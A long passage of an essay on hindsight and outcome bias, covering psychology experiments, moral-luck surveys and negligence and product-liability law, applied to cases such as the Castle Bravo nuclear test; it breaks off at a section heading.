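Research on hindsight bias began with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's doctoral work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), he gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, while the British commanders were used to fighting in the plains. The students then gave a probability for each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

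Fischhoff had one group of students read a passage about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one for each group. He assigned the endings at random, so three of these four groups were told something false. Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%.

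Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment with 367 students, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. Telling students that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This roughly doubled the odds, and the effect was larger when the outcome had seemed unlikely. If learning of Archer's disaster also doubled the odds a juror gave it, the juror would see a one-in-a-hundred risk as about one in fifty. But the least likely of Fischhoff's outcomes had an estimated probability of about 6%, so his results are a poor guide to how people misjudge very rare disasters.

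The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. The ending they read had therefore changed which evidence they thought important, as well as the odds they gave. Fischhoff quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark about Pearl Harbor that it is much easier after the event to separate relevant signals from irrelevant ones. For the same reason, anyone who now opens the Castle Bravo files will notice Plank's letter about fallout from the top of the cloud.

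Some rise in the estimates might be reasonable, since an outcome can be evidence about the odds. But that cannot justify the rise in Fischhoff's other two experiments, where the right answer was whatever uninformed students had said. In one, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still rated the announced outcome higher than uninformed students had in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the average gap of 9.2 points was not significantly smaller than in the first experiment. In the other, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who had not.

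People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, then asked them to recall their predictions between two weeks and six months after the trips. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The same bias may have affected Bethe's account of Trinity. When he recalled in 1991 how firmly his colleagues had ruled out ignition, he had known for 46 years that it did not happen. A calculation written down in 1942 would be better evidence of how confident the theorists had been.

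### Two replications that disagree

Two teams have repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked people to ignore what they knew, and their results conflict. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the bias in a study of 890 participants. They reported a Cohen's *d* of 0.60, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At that size, a random person from the group that knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than a random person from the other group about two times in three. In a second study, with 608 participants, the team repeated an experiment on judgements about the future from Paul Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977) and got 0.40.

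Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated Fischhoff's experiment with 431 people in Brazil in a preregistered study, described in the preprint *Hindsight Bias*. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they got a *d* of 0.12. An effect that small means that a person who knew the outcome would give a higher figure than a person who did not about 53% of the time. The interval they report, 0.07 to 0.37, is so lopsided around 0.12 that one of the numbers may be a misprint. They concluded that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability.

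The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register of replications, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The two failures are probably the same Brazilian study, since a sentence quoted from one is almost identical to a sentence in the other's abstract. The correct count is therefore more likely one success and one failure.

The two studies differ in country and sample size, and Seda and colleagues have so far published only a preprint. Sample size alone does not explain the disagreement. If the Brazilian team divided its 431 participants equally among five groups, a comparison of two groups would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time. Either the bias was weaker in Brazil, or the translation, the materials or the participants' attention weakened it. To find out which, researchers would have to use identical materials in both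 countries.

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that researchers have found hindsight bias in a wide variety of other experiments and in real settings, including medical diagnosis and the evaluation of patents. He is not a neutral reviewer of his own discovery, and researchers may publish confirmations more readily than failures. But later experiments on blame, by other researchers using different stories, also found that people estimate a higher probability of harm when they know the ending was bad. The direction of the bias is therefore credible, but its size in short stories with emotionally neutral endings is much less certain.

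Fischhoff's claim that people cannot set aside what they know is also open to doubt. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome initially put its probability at 59% on average. When the experimenters asked them to answer as if they did not know it, they lowered their estimate to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual gap between people who know an outcome and people who do not. Some hindsight bias may therefore come from how people understand the question, because someone asked how likely an event was may see no reason to leave out what they know. Fischhoff's students were clearly told to leave it out and still failed. The difference may be that the later participants had already given one answer, which made it obvious that the second should be lower.

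### How good was the decision?

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to test whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. In the first, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decisions in 15 medical cases, which varied in whether the patient or the physician had decided and whether the treatment had succeeded. They rated decisions higher when the treatment had succeeded, although some of them said that outcomes should not affect the rating. The experiment had too few participants to measure the size of the effect precisely. A later calculation gave a range of 0.06 to 0.99 for the effect size (*d*) in physicians' decisions.

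That calculation comes from *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), which repeated one of the cases with 692 online participants. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In the four versions of the case, either he or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation either succeeds or fails. Each participant read one version and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

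The operation was a good bet. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to those who survive it, the man can expect about 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it, leaving aside the pain. Participants had to state the 8% risk correctly before they could continue. Even so, they rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed, though 0.68 is still on the favourable side of the scale. The gap was wider when the physician had decided (*d* = 1.10) than when the patient had (0.77).

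Only 44 participants said that they should definitely or probably ignore the outcome. Even they rated the decision 1.71 when the operation succeeded and 0.96 when it failed, which repeats Baron and Hershey's finding with a larger but still small group. Most of the others said that the outcome should count. They may have been defending the rating they had just given, or they may have understood "the outcome" to include the results the patient could expect beforehand. But if they meant what they said, their ratings followed their principles, and calling this a bias assumes that those principles are mistaken. The example of Jill and the three drugs illustrated the case against them.

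Participants who read about a success were also more inclined to think that most people would have gone ahead with the operation (4.04 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale). Aiyer and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and warn against relying on it. Still, the result is a concern for anyone who judges negligence by asking what a reasonable person would have done, since knowing the outcome may affect their answer.

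The experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them, because no group rated the decision without learning the result. The team also used one of the original fifteen cases, in which some participants may have suspected that a good physician would have known the patient's risk was higher than 8%.

### Blaming Anna and Beth

Philosophers writing about moral luck have generally assumed that most people share the relative's reaction to Archer. Kneer and Machery tested this assumption in *No luck for moral luck* (2019) with a story about a bath. Anna is filling the tub for her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand beside the tub, believing that he will wait, and leaves him for five minutes. When she comes back, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but finds her son standing where she left him.

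In one group, 196 Americans recruited online each read about either Anna or Beth. They rated on seven-point scales how wrong it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was, how permissible her act was and how much punishment she deserved. A second group of 95 read about both mothers and rated each. The table gives the effect of the outcome as Cohen's *d*, and the share of the second group who gave the two mothers identical ratings.

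| Judgement | Effect, one story each | Effect, both stories | Same rating for both mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Among people who read only one mother's story, those who read about Anna assigned more blame than those who read about Beth. Among those who read both, about one in eight gave the two mothers different blame scores, and they accounted for all of the remaining difference. When the experimenters asked another 89 people directly whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, 87% agreed, but only 52% agreed that the two deserved the same punishment.

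Kneer and Machery then tried a story closer to a case of risky technology. John, a toymaker, switches to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead. He believes the company has solved them and does not test the paint. Three children die of lead poisoning. Frank makes the same choice, but his paint turns out to contain no lead. The results were much the same. Among 254 people who read one version, the effect of the outcome was 0.33 for blame and 1.07 for punishment. Among 320 who read both, 83% blamed the toymakers equally and 55% gave them the same punishment. The result also held when 140 people read a single story and imagined two endings. Another 121 people answered only an abstract question about two people who do the same thing with different luck. About three quarters thought the two should get the same verdict on wrongness and blame, and just over half thought they should get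 the same punishment.

John's luck is of a different kind from Archer's. The paint either contained lead or didn't when John bought it, and he could have tested it, whereas Archer could not have tested the next day's wind. John's position is more like that of the Bravo planners, who did not check how much fallout might come from the head of the cloud.

### Why the bad ending matters

To find out why readers judged Anna more harshly than Beth, Kneer and Machery had 566 more people each read one of the two bath stories. After judging the mother, participants answered questions about what she knew, believed and should have believed, and how probable an accident had been. Readers of the two stories did not differ significantly on what the mother had known or believed. But Anna's readers put the probability of an accident at 59%, compared with 47% for Beth's readers, and agreed more strongly that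 the mother should have believed an accident was likely.

A toddler left beside a bath for five minutes surely does not have an accident half the time, so people probably used the scale to express how dangerous the situation felt rather than to estimate the odds. The gap of about 11 points between the two percentages is more informative, and is close to the average gap in Fischhoff's first experiment.

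The researchers then used a statistical method called mediation analysis to test whether the outcome still affected moral judgements after allowing for differences in perceived probability and negligence. In the toymaker story, it no longer had a significant effect on wrongness or blame. This suggests that a bad ending makes harm seem more probable, which makes the person who ignored the danger seem more negligent and therefore more to blame. In the bath story, negligence explained only part of the effect on wrongness. In both stories, probability and negligence explained only part of the outcome's effect on punishment.

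If this is right, many people who seem to share the relative's view are making the juror's mistake. They blame Anna more because they think she was more careless, not because they think the same carelessness deserves more blame. Kneer and Machery call this a performance error, a slip in applying a standard that the person accepts. They compare it to misreading the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell", which most readers think is ungrammatical until they see that "raced" means "that somebody raced".

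Mediation analysis cannot prove that higher probability estimates led people to judge more harshly. In these experiments people judged the mother or the toymaker before estimating the probability, so some may have raised their estimate to justify their condemnation. Kneer and Skoczeń reversed the order. In their first experiment, 169 people read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river that flooded two years earlier. She has paid for flood protection before, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low. In the other, a downpour that "nobody saw coming" floods the houses, and a worker and his two children drown.

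Participants estimated the probability of a flood before they judged Ms Russel, and also rated how good her reasons had been for expecting none. The bad outcome again led to harsher judgements of blame and punishment. It increased blame by making her reasons seem worse, partly because this made her seem more negligent. Once Kneer and Skoczeń controlled for these factors, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on blame. Such factors explained only about a third of the effect on punishment. Participants had read that nobody foresaw the rain, but those who learned of the flood still thought her reasons for ignoring the danger were worse.

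### What a survey can settle about moral luck

Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle about resultant luck hardly arises. It arises only for people who believe both that Anna is more to blame than Beth and that luck should not affect blame, and they found that very few people believe the first when they see both cases. Defenders of moral luck have several replies.

One problem is the wording of the question. The experimenters asked how blameworthy each mother was "for leaving her son alone", which both had done. Someone could give them equal scores and still think that Anna is also to blame for a death, which is roughly Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and the degree of responsibility. Kneer and Machery mention a related problem raised by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who noticed that his own experiments had asked about "blame" and theirs about being "blameworthy".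 Unpublished work seems to support his view that judgements of blame depend more on the outcome than judgements of blameworthiness do.

People who see both stories can also guess what the experiment is about. In Baron and Hershey's original study, some participants gave the same rating twice because they remembered their first answer. People may give matching ratings because they have reflected on the question, or just because they want to appear consistent. Kneer and Machery treat matching ratings as a sign of reflection. The abstract question gives them some support, since most people who answered it without reading any story gave the same verdict.

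The punishment results are harder to dismiss. Between a third and a half of those who read both stories gave the unlucky person and the lucky one different punishments. Kneer and Machery argue that this poses no puzzle because punishment can depend on other considerations, such as deterrence. But they asked how much punishment each person *deserves*, and wanting to deter other parents is no reason to think that Anna deserves more than Beth. Lewis tried to defend the same inequality in punishment with his lottery but could not quite justify it.

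Even if nearly everyone blames Anna and Beth equally, a survey about baths does not affect Hartman's argument, which rests on an analogy with luck in circumstances. Moore's argument is more vulnerable, because he relies on the resentment and guilt people feel when harm occurs. If much of the resentment comes from misjudged odds, it is weaker evidence of what anyone deserves. The survey did not test guilt, since the experimenters asked people to judge strangers and never asked what they would feel in Anna's place. Nagel's wider problem also remains, since Kneer and Machery deliberately left out the other kinds of luck.

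### How to reduce the effect

Telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. According to *I knew it all along*, Fischhoff told participants in a 1977 study about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but it persisted. Half a century after his first experiments, he still reports that warnings have no discernible effect, though he thinks that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might help.

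Kneer and Skoczeń compared three ways of doing something like that. Across their whole project they ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, using the flood story and another about speeding at a junction. The remedies were:

- *Probability anchoring.* Participants estimate the likelihood of harm before they learn what happened.
- *Counterfactual priming.* They think about other ways in which events could have turned out.
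- *Probability stabilising.* An expert states how likely the harm was, given what was known before it happened.

Anchoring and priming reduced the effect of the outcome but did not remove it, so judgements of negligence and blame remained distorted. Stabilising the perceived probability worked best. Its success is also better evidence that perceived probability affects blame than any mediation analysis, because the experimenters manipulated the probability directly.

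This is hard to reconcile with the bypass experiment, where participants knew the 8% risk and the outcome still changed their ratings substantially. But the questions were different. Participants in the bypass case rated how correct a decision was, and most of them thought the outcome was relevant to that. In the flood story, the outcome seems to have affected blame mainly by leading participants to misjudge the odds or the farmer's reasons, and an expert can correct such a mistake. An expert's figure should have less effect on someone who thinks results matter in themselves. Accordingly, Kneer and Skoczeń do not regard the outcome's influence on deserved punishment as a bias.

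Other psychologists have had some success in reducing outcome bias by changing how people think about the decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Sezer and others did this by drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a verdict. Kneer and Machery cite earlier work by Gino, Moore and Bazerman, whose participants gave more similar verdicts on the lucky and the unlucky after the researchers primed them to think slowly and analytically. Kneer and Machery's own results suggest a simpler remedy, which is to put the unlucky case next to a lucky one.

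Each remedy is harder to apply to a real disaster. Anchoring needs judges who don't yet know the outcome, but anyone appointed to an inquiry into a famous accident already knows it. An inquiry could instead give outside forecasters the midnight weather briefing from Bikini, without the date and place, and ask them to estimate the chance that fallout would reach Rongelap. Stabilising needs a trustworthy figure for the risk. The Bravo planners never produced one, and an expert who works it out later will know the outcome, so the figure could bring back hindsight bias and give it more authority. Comparison with lucky cases may be the most practical remedy, since the other Castle shots and the Mike test also left records.

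### From short stories to real inquiries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes on an invented or abridged case. Fischhoff's participants were students in Israel, Kneer and Machery's were online workers from the United States, and Aiyer and colleagues' were also online workers. Kneer and Machery acknowledge that most research on moral luck has used Westerners, and the Brazilian study that did not find hindsight bias is a reason to take that limit seriously. The participants had no expertise in what they judged and did not have to defend their verdicts. By contrast, a historian may spend years on one decision, and the members of a commission argue with each other, question witnesses and publish their reasons.

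A little evidence comes from people with more at stake. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and gave them almost no information. They also cite work suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias in medical decisions. Experience may therefore reduce outcome bias without eliminating it. Psychologists have also tested jurors and professional judges, whose task is closer to a commission's, though trials have their own rules.

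Kneer and Machery point out that people judging others in ordinary life rarely see the lucky case beside the unlucky one. They resemble the participants who read only one story, and those participants showed the larger effect of outcome. Inquiries are in a similar position, because governments set them up after disasters and seldom after uneventful tests.

The experiments also leave out the selection of evidence. Every participant reads the same few facts, which the story's writer chose without favouring either ending, whereas a commission has to select from thousands of documents. Fischhoff's students rated the same fact as more or less relevant depending on the ending they had read. If the outcome also guides which letters an archivist pulls and which witnesses a lawyer calls, hindsight will have shaped the file before the commission judges anything. Careful deliberation would not correct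 that, because the commissioners would be reasoning well from a biased selection. No experiment with a 150-word passage can measure the size of this effect, and it could make real inquiries either more or less prone to hindsight than the students in Jerusalem.

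## How do courts judge a risk after the harm has happened?

A court that tries a negligence claim already knows that the risk ended badly, because nobody can sue without having suffered a loss. Archer's judge would read of a hundred deaths on the first page of the claim, while Boyd would never come before a judge. Yet the test for negligence is ex ante. According to Roese and Vohs (2012), the law of many nations allows a court to judge a defendant only by what he could reasonably have known when he acted.

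### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour, broke adrift, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore since the previous day. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault for leaving the barge unattended. He reasoned that this depended on the probability that it would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). A defendant who leaves out a precaution is at fault if *B* < *P* × *L*. Hand put no figures on these quantities, but decided that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

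Suppose that moving the settlers to safety for a week would have cost as much as Archer's government normally spends to prevent two deaths, for instance by improving roads. The probability of disaster was 0.01 and the loss would have been a hundred deaths, so the expected loss, *P* × *L*, was one death. The precaution would have cost more than that, so a court applying the formula would not find Archer negligent for leaving the settlers where they were. The juror who thinks the chance must have been one in ten gets an expected loss of ten deaths, five times the cost of the precaution, and finds him negligent.

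The threshold for negligence is *P* = *B*/*L*, which is 2% in this example. Hindsight bias reverses a verdict only if it moves the estimate of *P* across that threshold. If moving the settlers had cost a tenth as much, the threshold would have been 0.2%. Archer would then have been negligent on the true odds, and the juror's mistake would not have changed the verdict.

### Later knowledge and common practice

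The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is a standard authority against judging an old accident by later knowledge. In October 1947 Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley each had a minor operation at a hospital in Chesterfield and were left paralysed from the waist down. Their anaesthetist had injected a spinal anaesthetic from glass ampoules, which the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant. The courts accepted that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see, a danger doctors did not generally know about until a textbook described it in 1951. The Court of Appeal found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning wrote that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", but added that by 1954 it would be negligent not to realise the danger.

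Later knowledge can also overturn the explanation of an accident. In 1990 the anaesthetist C. D. D. Hutter argued that phenol was probably not to blame, and that the more likely cause was an acidic descaling fluid left in the hospital's steriliser. If he was right, the judges excused the hospital for failing to foresee something that had not happened, and no court ever considered whether its staff should have noticed the fluid.

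*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's judgments, limits the excuse that a precaution was not common practice. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale off New Jersey sank some of the barges. Other tugs nearby had heard weather broadcasts warning of the storm and taken shelter, but these two had no working radio. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable. But he wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He held the tugs unseaworthy and their owner liable.

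The two cases are compatible. The judges in Roe considered only what people could have known in 1947, and Hand refused to let an industry decide for itself how much care the known facts required. A court could therefore judge a director in 1953 by the evidence available then, without accepting that he did enough just because every other director did the same.

### The bridge at Duluth

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people who know the outcome can apply the Hand formula fairly. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge at Duluth. Debris could collect under the bridge in winter and flood the land upstream, unless the city paid an operator $100,000 a year to raise the bridge in time. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the formula the city should hire the operator if the annual probability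 of a preventable flood was above 10%.

One group of 25 acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire him. The others acted as jurors, and learned that the city had not hired him and that a bakery was suing after a flood. Both groups heard nearly identical testimony. The river had risen dangerously in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the bridge, and a retired dock inspector thought that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years. The court told the jurors to use the probability as it stood when the city made its decision.

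On the committee, 24% voted to hire the operator, but 57% of the jurors found the city negligent for not hiring him. Jurors also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood than the committee did. Across the whole study, fourteen participants put it at 5%, which gives an expected loss of $50,000, and eleven put it at 15%, which gives $150,000. The operator's cost was between those two amounts.

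About half the jurors also heard the judge warn that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard the warning, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the experiments in which this method had worked made people state or write down the alternatives, while their own experiment only invited people to imagine them.

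With so few participants, the true gap between committee and jurors could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The evidence put the risk close to the 10% threshold, where a small change in the estimate reverses many verdicts. The jurors were students who decided alone, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. Jurors who found the city liable gave an average estimate of 18%, close to the 16% given by committee members who voted to hire, so some may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to fit it. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the committee might have been the biased group, if people underestimate the chance of disasters that have not yet happened. Whichever group was wrong, a city that made the majority choice in good faith would have lost in court more often than not.

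### Sitting judges

Hindsight can bias professional judges, even though they have more practice than students at ignoring information they are not supposed to consider. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a study in which the German researchers Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan tested 84 judges at training courses. All the judges read the same criminal case, but only a randomly chosen group learned how it had ended. Those who knew the ending thought the harm that occurred was more foreseeable and more often found the defendant negligent. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether harm of some kind had been foreseeable. The judges were about 31 on average and had at most eight years of trial experience, so the result may not hold for senior judges.

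Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, conclude that judges are prone to systematic error but sometimes resist mistakes that other adults make. With Chris Guthrie, they had earlier asked 167 federal magistrate judges what result they would have predicted for a hypothetical appeal. Among judges told that the higher court had affirmed the original decision, 81.5% said they would have predicted an affirmance, a far larger share than among judges told of another result. In other work, they found that knowing a search had turned up evidence made little difference to how judges ruled on whether police had good enough grounds for it. Perhaps the detailed case law on searches gives judges something to follow besides their impression of the facts.

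It is less clear whether judges do better than juries. Hastie and Viscusi reported that judges were less susceptible to hindsight than citizens eligible for jury service, but the law professor Richard Lempert criticized their study as a basis for changing the law. Viscusi disclosed that Exxon had partly funded the work. The company was then contesting a jury's $5 billion punitive damages award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The funding is a reason to want an independent replication, though it does not make the finding false.

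All these experiments rest on the assumption that ordinary people and the law mean the same thing by reasonable conduct. Kneer tested that assumption and found that mock jurors call conduct less reasonable when it turns out badly. He concluded that this is not a bias, because the everyday concept of reasonableness is sensitive to outcomes. If he is right, even a juror who estimated the risk correctly could apply a different standard from the one the judge meant.

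### How courts compensate

Kamin and Rachlinski had no remedy for hindsight bias in 1995. In *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, Rachlinski (2000) argued that courts had long been working around it without psychologists' help. He compared courts with civil engineers, who estimate how much support a building needs and then multiply by three to eight because they know their estimates are unreliable.

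Judges exclude some evidence that nobody could have had before the harm. American courts do not let a claimant prove fault by showing that the defendant made repairs after the accident. Any invention can look obvious once somebody has made it, so in patent disputes courts consider whether the invention met a long-felt need and sold well from the start. Courts also dismiss claims in which a bad outcome is the only evidence of fault.

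An example from Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich shows how weak that evidence can be. In a warehouse, workers secure one barrel in a thousand carelessly. A badly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a well-secured one 1% of the time. If a barrel falls on a passer-by, the probability that it was carelessly secured rises from 0.1% to only 8.3%, because careful workers handle almost all the barrels. About 40% of the federal judges who answered chose the correct range from four options. *Hindsight Evidence* proposes that a court give weight to an outcome to the extent that it was more likely under one side's version of the facts than under the other's. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) adds that critics of hindsight in court have not adequately separated hindsight bias from a rational inference about what the defendant believed. A juror who learns that a car skidded may reasonably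 conclude that there was ice and that the driver could see it.

The other way to avoid the problem of hindsight is to judge people by a standard set before the accident. Courts treat following a safety regulation or trade custom as evidence of care. Custom protects doctors more fully, since Rachlinski reports that those who followed prevailing medical practice escape liability. Company directors are not liable for merely negligent business decisions. Rachlinski traces these doctrines partly to worry about hindsight, but there are other reasons for them, such as encouraging companies to take commercial risks.

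Courts have not protected trustees in the same way. From the eighteenth century, English judges kept a short list of approved investments, at first only government bonds, and a trustee who bought anything else had to repay any loss. Rachlinski attributes the difference to who decides the facts. He argues that judges make rules to correct the errors they see juries make, but in trust cases judges decide the facts themselves and would have to notice their own errors.

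These corrections are imprecise. Excluding evidence of later repairs also excludes some useful evidence, and Rachlinski warns that worry about hindsight can give courts an excuse to dismiss claimants they dislike. Being more lenient in general is not enough either. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou (2025) modelled auditors who take excessive care because they expect biased judges, and found that neither a cap on liability nor a lower standard of care is generally a good remedy. A two-stage trial, in which the people who rule on negligence are not told about the accident, would address the bias directly, but it is hard to hide an accident from people who know they are at a trial. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest the smaller step of giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had, though this would not work for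 a famous disaster.

### Strict liability

Some activities remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. American courts apply strict liability to these *abnormally dangerous activities*, so the people who carry them out must pay for the resulting harm even if they were not at fault. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. Judges decide whether an activity qualifies by considering how likely and how serious the harm is, whether care could remove the risk, how common the activity is and whether it suits the place. Hindsight may affect that decision, but once it is made, the court doesn't have to work out what the defendant should have foreseen.

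Suppose Archer's government is strictly liable and moving the settlers still costs more than the expected harm. If the government cares only about cost, it will leave them in place, as it would under the Hand formula, but it will have to compensate their families if the wind turns. Under the negligence rule, the families would bear the loss.

Strict liability is the closest modern law comes to the rule Taleb and Sandis recommend, that anyone who endangers others should share in the damage. Strict liability works badly when the damage exceeds what the defendant owns. If a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $100 billion of harm, it imposes an expected loss of $1 billion on other people. Its own expected loss is at most $10 million, or 1% of its worth, so it would refuse to spend $50 million on removing the risk.

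Americans who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear test site could not sue under strict liability, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government does not allow it. They sued for negligence instead, and in 1984 a federal judge in Utah ruled for some of them. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 1987 because the statute exempts officials' discretionary policy choices. In 1990 Congress set up a fund that paid $50,000 to downwinders with certain cancers, without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault or that fallout had caused their illness. In the same act, Congress apologised to them on behalf of the nation.

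### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The European Union's first product liability directive, of 1985, also made manufacturers pay without proof of fault, but they could escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on the market was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence, and governments could choose not to offer it.

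The European defence for undiscoverable risks is harder to satisfy than the test in *Roe*. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that manufacturers are judged against the most advanced accessible knowledge, even if neither they nor their industry had it. The court's adviser had thought it unfair to expect a European company to know of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. In 2001 an English judge refused the defence to the suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C. No test could identify the infected bags when the blood was supplied, but the suppliers knew that some bags would be infected, so the risk itself was discoverable. The Supreme Court of New Jersey went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, a 1982 asbestos case, holding manufacturers liable for not warning of dangers that they said nobody could have known about. Two years later the court limited that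 ruling to the circumstances of the case.

The European Union replaced its 1985 product liability directive in 2024. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is separate from the laws written specifically for AI developers. Member states have to adopt it by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after that date, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones.

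The directive keeps the defence, but the relevant knowledge now includes what became discoverable while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. Software usually stays under its maker's control if the maker keeps updating it, so a developer may lose the defence if researchers expose a flaw after release and the developer doesn't fix it. Governments can keep existing national laws that deny the defence, and can deny it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies this. The directive also states that a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later.

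### What moral judgement can borrow

The legal rules help with Castle Bravo because they separate what the planners could not have known from what they knew they didn't know. *Roe* suggests that we should not blame them for lacking measurements from inside such clouds, which scientists first made in 1956. But they knew how few data they had, which puts them closer to the blood suppliers than to Roe's anaesthetist. A ship took the people of Ujelang away before the Mike test, which is evidence that a precaution was available, like the working radios on the other tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*.

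Under the Hand formula, the planners needed to know only whether the chance that fallout would reach Rongelap exceeded the cost of a ship divided by the harm to the islanders, a fraction that must have been small. After Plank's warning, it is hard to see how they could have been confident that the chance was smaller than that. This argument does not depend on the wind that day or the doses the islanders received. The larger danger zone that the task force drew for later tests would not strengthen it, for the same reason that courts exclude evidence of later repairs.

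Moral judgement can also separate compensation from blame, as the law does. The families of those who died in Archer's case should not have to prove that he was a bad man to get help, and compensation from his government would not show that he was one.

The Hand formula transfers less well. It adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them, so a saving to Archer's government can outweigh a danger to people who never agreed to it. Even if a court correctly found that Archer was not negligent, the settlers could still complain that nobody asked them. Negligence in civil law is also an imperfect guide to blame, because judges hold defendants to the standard of a reasonable person even if they were incapable of meeting it.

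Some legal protections exist for reasons that do not apply to moral judgement. Courts shield company directors from liability partly so that they will take risks for shareholders who chose to invest, and Congress exempted officials' policy choices from liability partly so that judges would not second-guess the government. Neither reason bears on whether a test director deserves blame from people who never chose to live with his risk. Moral judgement also does not require a claimant who was harmed, so anyone who obtains Boyd's file can ask whether he should have moved his settlers, without having to set aside knowledge of a disaster.

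## Which standards did the US inquiry into radiation experiments apply?

President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994 to find out what the government had done between 1944 and 1974 and to identify the standards for judging it. The bioethicist Ruth Faden chaired the committee, and thirteen of its fourteen members were experts in fields such as bioethics, radiation medicine, history and law. The committee could not convict anyone or award damages. Unlike a court, which hears from people who have suffered a loss, it could also consider people whom the government had endangered, or used without asking, and who had come to no visible harm.

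The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments identified nearly 4,000 experiments that the government had sponsored in those years, but found only fragmentary records of most of them, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*. It therefore examined eight kinds of case closely, including injections of plutonium, deliberate releases of radiation, and studies of uranium miners and of people in the Marshall Islands, where Bravo's fallout had landed. In the fourth chapter of its final report, published in October 1995, the committee explained how to judge such old events fairly.

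### Three kinds of standard

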